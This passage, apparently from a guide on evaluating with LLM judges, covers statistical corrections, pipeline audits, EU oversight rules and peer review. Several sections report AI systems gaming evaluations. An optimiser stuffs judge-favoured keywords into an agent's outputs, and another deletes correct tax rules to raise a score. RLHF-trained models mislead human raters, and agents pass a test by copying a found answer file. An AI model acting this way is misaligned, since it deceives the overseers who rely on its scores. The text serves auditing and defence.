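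Lee and colleagues calculate where that change happens. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the supply of model-scored answers is unlimited, both must be above about 85% before this method can beat hand-grading with the same number of labels. At 90%, it does better when the true share is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot answers, so whether the method helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

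The correction can also produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate used only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

No formula can correct a reported share that contains no information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but people found 23 separate defects in them. With faults as the positive outcome, a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. This was partly due to bad engineering, since the LLM judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations, but the developers had not connected its notes to the check.

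### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the average gap between human and model scores. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

estimate = average model score on the other answers + average of (human score − model score) on the human-graded sample

Suppose the model judge passes 66% of 1,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, it passes 67% and human graders pass 62%. The human pass rate is 5 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 answers is 61%. The method also works for marks on a scale, where the basic Rogan–Gladen formula does not apply.

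With *n* model-scored answers and *m* human-graded ones, the variance is:

variance = Var(model score)/n + Var(human score − model score)/m

The first term shrinks as the judge scores more answers. The second grows with how much the gap between the judge's and human scores varies from answer to answer, so a judge that is always 5 points too generous adds nothing to it. If the gap varies more than the human scores do, the corrected average is less precise than the average from the hand-graded sample alone.

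A weighted version of PPI, known as PPI++, reduces that risk by limiting the judge's influence:

estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the other answers − model average on the sample)

The estimate is the human average when the weight λ is 0 and plain PPI when λ is 1. In the example, the judge passed 67% of the sample but 66% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average by chance. The correction therefore lowers the human figure of 62%, by one percentage point in plain PPI and by less with a smaller λ.

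The best weight is Cov(human, model) / [(1 + m/n) × Var(model)]. If ρ is the correlation between human and model scores, the variance is then:

variance = [Var(human score)/m] × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]

The second bracket can't be larger than 1, so with the optimal weight the estimate is never less precise than human labels alone.

The table applies these formulas to a case where 60% of answers are truly correct, with 1,000 answers scored by the model and a random 200 graded by people. About 120 of the 200 would be correct and 80 incorrect, and this split hardly changes the Rogan–Gladen margins.

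| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 | ±4.8 |
| Plain PPI | ±6.5 | ±4.3 |
| Weighted PPI, optimal weight | ±5.6 | ±3.9 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Labels from a random sample also give a direct estimate of the share of correct answers, which Rogan–Gladen doesn't use.

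Even a very large number of model scores can bring only a modest gain in precision. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the share of relevant products among the top four results of a shopping search. People graded the results of 30 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged those of 60,000. Adding the model's judgements reduced the standard error, which measures the typical chance error in the estimate, from 4.45 to 3.50. Having people grade about 18 more searches would have achieved the same reduction, since precision grows with the square root of the sample size. The model's judgements cost $946, and most of that money was unnecessary because 3,000 model-judged searches gave nearly the same result as 60,000.

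Divekar, who works at Amazon, also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements. Divekar could not tell the versions apart using the raw model scores, but the corrected scores gave the order that a trial with customers later confirmed. Divekar does not report whether the 100 human labels alone would have given the same order.

### Why the saving is at most half for a weak judge

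As the number of model-scored answers grows, the precision of weighted PPI approaches what 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels would give on their own. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can be more precise with the same random sample. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. An organisation that would otherwise need 400 human labels would still need at least 200, however many answers the judge scored.

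For example, suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers. These mistakes do the least harm if the judge catches every wrong answer but also fails 100 correct ones. All 800 passes are then correct, but only half of the 200 fails are.

Before the judge's verdict, each answer has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, which adds up to 90 for all 1,000. Afterwards, the 800 answers it passed have no variance, and the 200 it failed have 0.25 each, or 50 in total. The judge therefore multiplies the value of the human labels by at most 90/50, or 1.8. This limit approaches 2 as the system and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

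High agreement with the reference labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of the answers were right and the judge passed a random 90% of all answers, its average score would be correct and it would agree with the reference labels 82% of the time. But it would save no human labels, because its verdicts would be unrelated to which answers were right.

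The proof compares the judge's agreement rate to the evaluated system's own score, which is a fair comparison only when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is much easier, as with checking a completed sudoku, the judge can be far more accurate than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge which makes half as many mistakes as the system could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to four. The proof also covers only unbiased estimates, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from methods that accept a little bias.

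Most gains in their experiments were smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the multiplier stayed below two, often well below, for every system except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than its judges. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the multiplier came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it.

Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no consistently helped. With this change, Llama 3.1 405B slightly more than doubled the effective number of human labels when it judged a model only 5% less accurate than itself, but the gain was less than twofold when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Dividing the items into groups before sampling also rarely raised the gain above twofold for leading models.

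These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the systems that organisations want to evaluate, and the limit depends on the difference in accuracy between the two.

### The dispute over which correction to use

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether precision or robustness matters more. Chen, Lu and colleagues argue for precision in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). They prove that with large random samples, plain PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no scores, weighted PPI is as precise as any standard method can be.

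They tested this on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random tenth of the human votes as the sample. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful, while weighted PPI's were 27 to 30 points wide.

That comparison makes weighted PPI look more useful than it was. Each sample had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the textbook formula applied to those votes alone gives an interval of about 23 to 26 points. The judges had a Youden's J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores added little information. An organisation in this position would do better to use the human votes alone.

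Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is more robust than plain PPI to changes in the share of correct answers. This matters because organisations often reuse an old human-graded sample, in which that share may differ from the new set's. Suppose the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and that 75% of the answers are correct in the old sample but only 50% in the new set. In the old sample, the judge's errors cancel out, so the average gap between its scores and the human grades is zero. In the new set, the judge marks 60% of answers as correct. Plain PPI makes no correction, so its estimate is 10 points too high, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, which is the correct 50%.

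This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. They may well change if the new answers come from a different system or the questions are harder. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the human-graded sample is drawn at random from the answers being evaluated, it differs from the rest only by chance, so the more precise method is the better choice. An organisation that can't take a fresh sample is safer using Rogan–Gladen, provided it has evidence that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

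### Comparing systems and groups

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where that condition fails. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers. Their Youden's J was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

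| Method | Gemma 3's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one sample for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Weighted PPI, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with one human-graded sample made the error larger than leaving them uncorrected, and the confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong winner looked certain. Weighted PPI picked the right winner because it had a separate sample for each model, but it greatly exaggerated the winner's lead. Fiedler shows that if weighted PPI has to rely on another model's sample, its only unbiased version is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

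Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. In biology, these figures were a clear warning. On mathematics questions, J did not differ reliably between the two models, but Rogan–Gladen with a shared sample still gave these almost equally accurate models clearly different scores. A worrying J is therefore a reason to stop, but sharing a sample can be unsafe even when J looks fine.

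The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 essays on four topics by American students who were learning English. Six LLM judges scored each essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a human-graded sample, the averaged scores had a kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, which researchers often describe as substantial agreement.

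Standard tests on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had been too generous to essays about being busy and slightly too harsh on those about distance learning. After a PPI correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

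In Arawjo's simulations, high agreement between the model and human graders often went with more false findings. On rating scales, the risk was greatest when common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error agrees well with people, but the low error also makes any small, consistent bias towards one group show up as statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81. Arawjo therefore advises correcting the scores no matter how high the agreement is, and offers a free program, evalstats, that does so.

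### When the sample is very small

The promise that weighted PPI is never worse than human labels alone assumes that someone knows the best weight. In practice, the weight comes from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what this costs. For scores that follow a bell curve, and with unlimited model scores, weighted PPI beats *m* human labels alone only if the correlation between human and model scores exceeds:

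1 / √(m − 2)

The threshold is 0.28 with 15 labels and 0.19 with 30. A good judge easily exceeds it, but a small sample may not show whether the judge is good. In the paper's example with yes-or-no scores, weighted PPI was the best method across the plausible range of judges with 50 labels, but no method was best across that range with 20.

Using the same labels to choose the weight and make the estimate also biases the result slightly and tends to make the interval too narrow. The remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the labels, make the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each weight is then chosen from fewer labels, so the judge has to be better. At 30 labels, the required correlation rises from 0.19 to 0.28.

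Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. Their method uses the human-graded sample to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then estimates the true share as the value that best fits all the data within those ranges. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with weighted PPI and similar methods. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and applying the method to each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

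Lowering the squared error by 9% makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, so the simpler version is hardly worth the trouble. The ranges may also be wrong, and their theory shows that fixed but wrong error rates leave a bias that more data does not remove. The method suits a team that has few labels and can tolerate a slight bias, but not one that has to defend an exact figure.

### Choosing the size and make-up of the sample

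1. Decide what the total is for and how precise it must be. The table shows roughly how many human labels an estimate needs if about 60% of answers are correct and the supply of model scores is unlimited. Here ρ² is the square of the correlation between human and model scores.

| Judge | Margin of ±5 points | Margin of ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 369 labels | 1,024 labels |
| ρ² = 0.2 | 295 | 820 |
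| ρ² = 0.4 | 221 | 615 |
| ρ² = 0.6 | 148 | 410 |

2. Estimate ρ² from a pilot or from earlier work with a similar judge. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using from about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, and not below 0.2. A pilot of 30 gives only a rough figure, so plan for a somewhat worse judge than it suggests.

3. Work out what the judge would add. With *N* answers in total, of which people grade *m*, the result is about as precise as this many human labels:

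effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

With 30 human labels, 300 answers in total and a ρ² of 0.4, the corrected average is as precise as an average of 47 human labels. If people could grade the extra 17 answers in an afternoon, the judge isn't needed.

4. Have the model score at least ten times as many answers as people grade, if that many exist. By the formula for weighted PPI, ten times as many already gives about 90% of the possible reduction in variance, and Divekar found almost no further gain beyond 100 times.

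5. Finish adjusting the judge's prompt before drawing the sample, and use other answers to do it. A judge that someone has tuned on the human-graded sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

6. Draw the sample at random from the answers being evaluated, and don't show the graders the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed them, which risks anchoring the graders. The correction also copies any mistakes that the graders make.

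7. Grade answers from every system or group in the comparison. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each, and evalstats reports no corrected results below 15. If the systems answered the same questions, grade their answers to the same random subset, because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

8. When faults are rare, spend most of the labels on answers the judge passed. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies as unsafe, and people grade 150 of the flagged replies and 150 of the others. They confirm 60% of the flagged replies and find three unsafe ones, or 2%, among the rest. The estimated total is 120 + 196 = 316 unsafe replies, and most of it rests on those three. Labels on the flagged replies would do little to make it more precise. If the two groups have different chances of selection, the estimate has to weight each by its true size, as this one does.

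9. For Rogan–Gladen with an existing pool of human-graded answers, choose how many correct and incorrect ones to use. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each to get a rough sensitivity and specificity, then set the ratio of incorrect to correct answers at about (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. When their example judge reports 66%, 200 labels split almost evenly, with 94 incorrect and 106 correct answers. When it reports 42%, the split is about 141 to 59. PPI would need reweighting to use a sample chosen this way, because its mix of answers no longer matches the full set.

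10. Choose the correction before looking at the results, since picking the most flattering one afterwards brings back the bias. Report the raw and corrected shares, the confidence interval, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels behind each figure.

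## Auditing a running pipeline for manipulation, drift and loss of skill

A correction based on a human-graded sample assumes that little has changed since the sample was graded. But after a few months, the judge may be a new version, the work may come from different writers or models, and the reviewers may have grown used to having help.

### When the judged text sways the judge

Once people know that an LLM judge decides their mark, they have a reason to tailor their writing to it. Some attempts are crude, such as instructions hidden in submitted scientific papers, but ordinary text can mislead a judge too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question and an answer, with or without a short explanation supporting the answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation,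 but only 29.7% of those with an ordinary one. Explanations using deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect (29.9%), so a writer can mislead a judge without meaning to.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. About half of the answers in that test were wrong, so the two changes nearly cancelled out and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. If 90% of the answers had been correct, the same rates would have raised accuracy from about 73% to 82%, even though the judges were catching fewer wrong answers. An organisation that tracks only accuracy would see an improvement, so it should separately track the share of faulty items that the judge catches.

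Judges differ in how easily explanations sway them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Telling judges to be cautious, or having them solve the question first, gave limited protection that varied by model. An easy check is to judge a sample of items with and without their explanations, and to send those that pass only with the explanation to a person for review.

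People may not recognise the text that sways a model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model judges consistently found GPT-4o's legal arguments the least persuasive, but neither of the two law graduates ranked them last. This is weak evidence, because the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

An automatic system can find a judge's preferences without anyone looking for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score on legal documents. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program told the agent to put them in every explanation. The agent's score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. This is one engineer's account of systems with small test sets, but it suggests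 a useful warning sign, which is that the judge's scores rise while blind human grades of the same work stay flat.

### When a model learns what people approve of

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model then learns to score well with the reward model. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training can reward such answers.

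Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the models were trained with RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, depending on the setting, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

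Later work weakened this result considerably. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports faults in the story experiment's training that meant the model could learn almost nothing except how to sound convincing. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not check answers against it. The model being trained saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it.

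The critics fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer base model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the experiment with human graders, and they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real graders often cannot check a long source.

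The original experiment therefore suggests what can happen when whoever gives the rewards cannot check the facts, but it does not show that ordinary training makes models misleading. A later study, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, and that basing the rewards on how it persuaded people as well helped to reduce it.

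The warning sign is that reviewers approve more of a new model's answers, but experts who have the source and enough time to check it find no fewer mistakes. Giving every reviewer the source also helps.

### When the judge or the judged system changes

Some organisations train their own small model as a judge because it is cheaper to run than a leading general model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such judges assess answers from newer models. The researchers trained three open models, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the test answers came from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

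All nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of the drop may have come from stronger models making subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them than the old judges, so out-of-date training was at least part of the problem. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on the older answers, where the change ranged from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.1-point gain.

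New questions caused even larger drops. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that were not in their training than on new answers to familiar ones, by up to 10.2 points. An exam board that sets new questions every year should therefore retest its judge even if the students haven't changed. The experiments covered small judges on questions with definite answers, so the size of the drop may differ for essays or for a general model that an organisation prompts but doesn't train.

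Switching to a newer judge is not a reliable remedy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax judge the same pairs of answers. Accuracy did not reliably change from one release to the next on any of the three datasets.

Two versions of the judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no items but they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 20% of them. A student could fail under one version and pass under the next.

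The software around the judge can also distort scores. In one of Wahi's early systems, an automatic edit deleted the judge's marking criteria. The judge's replies no longer contained usable scores, so the software gave everything 3 out of 5. This happened to reduce the average error against human scores from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken version as an improvement, until a person noticed. A sudden cluster of identical scores and a rise in replies that the software could not read would have revealed the fault at once.

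### When corrections bring the judge's errors back

Many organisations use reviewers' corrections to retrain the judge or rewrite its instructions. If the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts first, anchoring will have left some of its errors in place. Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and reviewers would correct 80 of those errors if they worked blind but correct only 50 after seeing its verdicts. Even if the reviewers add no errors of their own, the labels still contain 50 of the judge's.

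The judge is 90% accurate but scores 95% against these labels. Retraining on them trains it to repeat those 50 wrong verdicts. Because the training data and the test now contain the same mistakes, the next version may score even higher.

The evidence for this loop comes from separate sources. Schroeder and colleagues showed that people's labels move towards a model's suggestions, and that the model then scores much better against those labels. Wahi shows what wrong labels can do to a system that learns from them, although a software fault caused the errors rather than anchoring. A program that turned reviewers' comments into labels recorded some contracts as compliant when the reviewers had found violations. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses therefore seemed to be wrong, and the automatic optimiser deleted the tax rules from its instructions, which raised the agent's score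 but made it worse at the job.

If reviewers who see the judge's verdicts agree with it more each month, but people who grade without seeing them do not, the reviewers are probably repeating its errors in their labels. The safest labels for retraining come from people who graded before seeing any verdict. The organisation also needs a separate, reasonably large set of test labels that it never uses for training. Most of Wahi's test sets held only four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points.

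### When people lose practice

A person who relies on a model may become worse at doing the task without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

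The study compared only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often men, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is another possible cause. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that the centres became much busier. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The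 number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, as people do when a tool takes over a task. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

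*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill than this one. A Norwegian trial has since given a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. They found a growth of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped.

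Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so skill may fall while doctors use AI and recover after they stop. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest growths. Its experienced doctors' rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the estimate is uncertain enough to allow for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

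Finding growths on a moving image is very different from judging an essay or a safety report, so neither study predicts how quickly a reviewer of text would lose skill. In both settings, the warning sign is that accuracy without help falls while accuracy with help stays level. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately and scheduling regular practice without AI. Withholding the model's help on about 5% of items would serve both purposes.

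### Seeded items with known answers

A seeded item is one with a known answer that the organisation mixes into the normal work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends planting wrong verdicts, which tests the reviewers; testing the model requires only a faulty item. Seeded items copied from the pipeline's real mistakes need some details changed so that nobody recognises them.

Suppose reviewers caught 90% of faulty items at launch, and the organisation wants to notice if this falls to 80%. It can accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The approximate number of seeded items is:

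n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact chances vary a little:

| Seeded items | Raise an alarm at | Chance of a false alarm if detection is still 90% | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 misses | 4% | 37% |
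| 50 | 9 misses | 6% | 69% |
| 80 | 13 misses | 5% | 84% |
| 200 | 28 misses | 4% | 99% |

About 80 seeds are therefore enough to detect the fall, while 20 would miss it more often than not. This assumes the original 90% is exact. If it was also estimated from a sample, comparing the two periods takes about 160 seeds in each. A team that checks every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each check, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should test a second batch of seeds after a first alarm before changing anything.

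The 80 seeds measure the whole team's detection rate. If one of ten reviewers starts approving everything without looking, that rate falls only from 90% to 81%, and the total doesn't show who is responsible. Checking each person as precisely would take 800 seeds, so a small team will usually have to collect individual results over a longer period.

Seeds can also make reviewers look better than they are. In a stream of 2,000 items with 20 real faults, adding 80 seeds raises the share of faulty items from 1% to nearly 5%. Reviewers who see a fault every 20 items may stay more alert than those who see one every 100. Spreading the seeds over several months reduces this problem but delays the alarm.

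Wahi plants a different kind of item, called a canary, which no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score on a set that contains one shows that something has leaked. The idea came from a badly written test case that required an agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. Some agents passed it by copying from a file of expected answers they had found. Those runs scored 100%, compared with 68.1% when the agents could not reach the file.

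### Why override rates need blind regrading

Many organisations watch the override rate, the share of the model's verdicts that reviewers change. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret. The table assumes throughout that reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the model's correct verdicts.

| | Model's verdicts wrong | Model's errors that reviewers catch | Override rate | Final verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
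| At launch | 10% | 80% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Later, with a better model | 4% | 80% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Later, with inattentive reviewers | 10% | 33% | 5.1% | 8.5% |

The override rate halves both when the model gets better and when reviewers become inattentive, but the final verdicts improve in the first case and become much worse in the second. Checking whether the overrides were right doesn't help much to distinguish the two cases, because about 63% are right with the better model and 65% with the inattentive reviewers.

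The difference lies in the verdicts that reviewers accepted. In a random sample of 200 of them, an expert would find about two errors with the better model and about 14 with the inattentive reviewers. Blind regrading means giving such a sample to someone who sees neither the model's verdict nor the first reviewer's. The sample should also include some overrides, to show how often reviewers overturn correct verdicts. The same regrades can be used to update the statistical correction of the model's average scores.

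### Retesting after every update

Two test sets help to show why a model judge's accuracy has fallen. The first is a frozen set of items with reference labels, which the organisation reruns after every change to the model, prompt or software. The second is a fresh random sample of current work that people grade blind. If accuracy falls on the frozen set, the judge or its software has probably changed. If accuracy falls only on the fresh sample, the work has probably changed, either because it is harder or because writers have learned what raises the judge's scores.

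Before an update, auditors should run the old and new versions on the same items and count missed faults and false alarms separately. If the new version corrects 30 of the old one's errors on 500 items and makes 25 new ones, its accuracy rises by one percentage point. But if all 30 corrected errors were false alarms and 20 of the new errors are missed faults, the new version misses 20 more faults than the old one and is a worse safety check.

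Some suppliers update a model without changing its name. An organisation should use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and otherwise run part of the frozen set every week. It should also retest the reviewers after an update, because they need to look for different things if the model's errors have changed.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. Before launch, the organisation should decide which results will pause the pipeline and name someone with the authority to pause it. Ideally, that person's performance targets don't depend on how many items the pipeline processes.

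For some uses, European law will require part of this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that marks students' work or evaluates job applicants. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
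- remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under the Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that EU legislators agreed in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including exams and hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

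Many of the pipelines described so far fall outside these rules. A company that scores its own chatbot's answers, for example, is not usually running a high-risk system. Even in education, the Act exempts some tools that pose no significant risk. Its preamble gives the example of software that checks, after grading, whether a teacher departed from their usual pattern. A second reader might also be exempt, but not if it profiles individual students.

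### The objection that oversight shifts the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues against relying on such policies because, on his reading of the evidence, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. People follow wrong advice, override correct advice and struggle to tell which is which.

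Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the decision. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case and no access to the source could be held responsible for errors that nobody in that position would have caught.

The AI Act addresses part of this objection, since it places its duties on suppliers and on the organisations that use their systems, and requires overseers to have real authority and support. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study knew that the assistant could be wrong and still followed its wrong verdicts.

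Another reply is that people sometimes do the job well. They caught fake photographs that every model missed, and clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when a model prompted them to look again. People's ability to oversee a model therefore has to be tested separately for each task. This fits Green's own proposal that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

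It may also be worth employing a person to explain and change decisions, even if that person does not improve accuracy. But the organisation should not then present them as a safeguard against the model's errors.

Seeded items provide the evidence that Green asks for. If trained reviewers catch only 30% of planted errors in the time they have, the organisation knows that their approval offers little protection. It can give them more time, better information or fewer cases, or stop using the system. If it changes nothing, the managers who saw the result are responsible for the errors reviewers miss.

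## Scientific peer review as a worked case

Peer reviewers tell authors how to improve a paper and advise an editor or conference committee on whether to publish it. To improve a paper, authors can combine good points from different readers, and a bad suggestion mostly wastes the authors' time. But the editor or committee has to reach a single verdict on publication, so a second opinion helps only if someone can tell which of the two to believe.

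The publishing decision is also harder to test, because nobody has reliable reference labels for a paper's quality. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. If a model disagrees with a committee, the committee may well be wrong.

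Journals and conferences are turning to AI because they receive too many papers. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release, according to its AI task force in *More Versus Better* (2026). Reviewers also use AI without waiting for permission. A detection program labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, an AI conference, as fully AI-generated. Bans are hard to enforce. In 2026, ICML, another AI conference, used specially marked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Baumann and colleagues report that the conference flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers.

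### Checking the reviewer's draft

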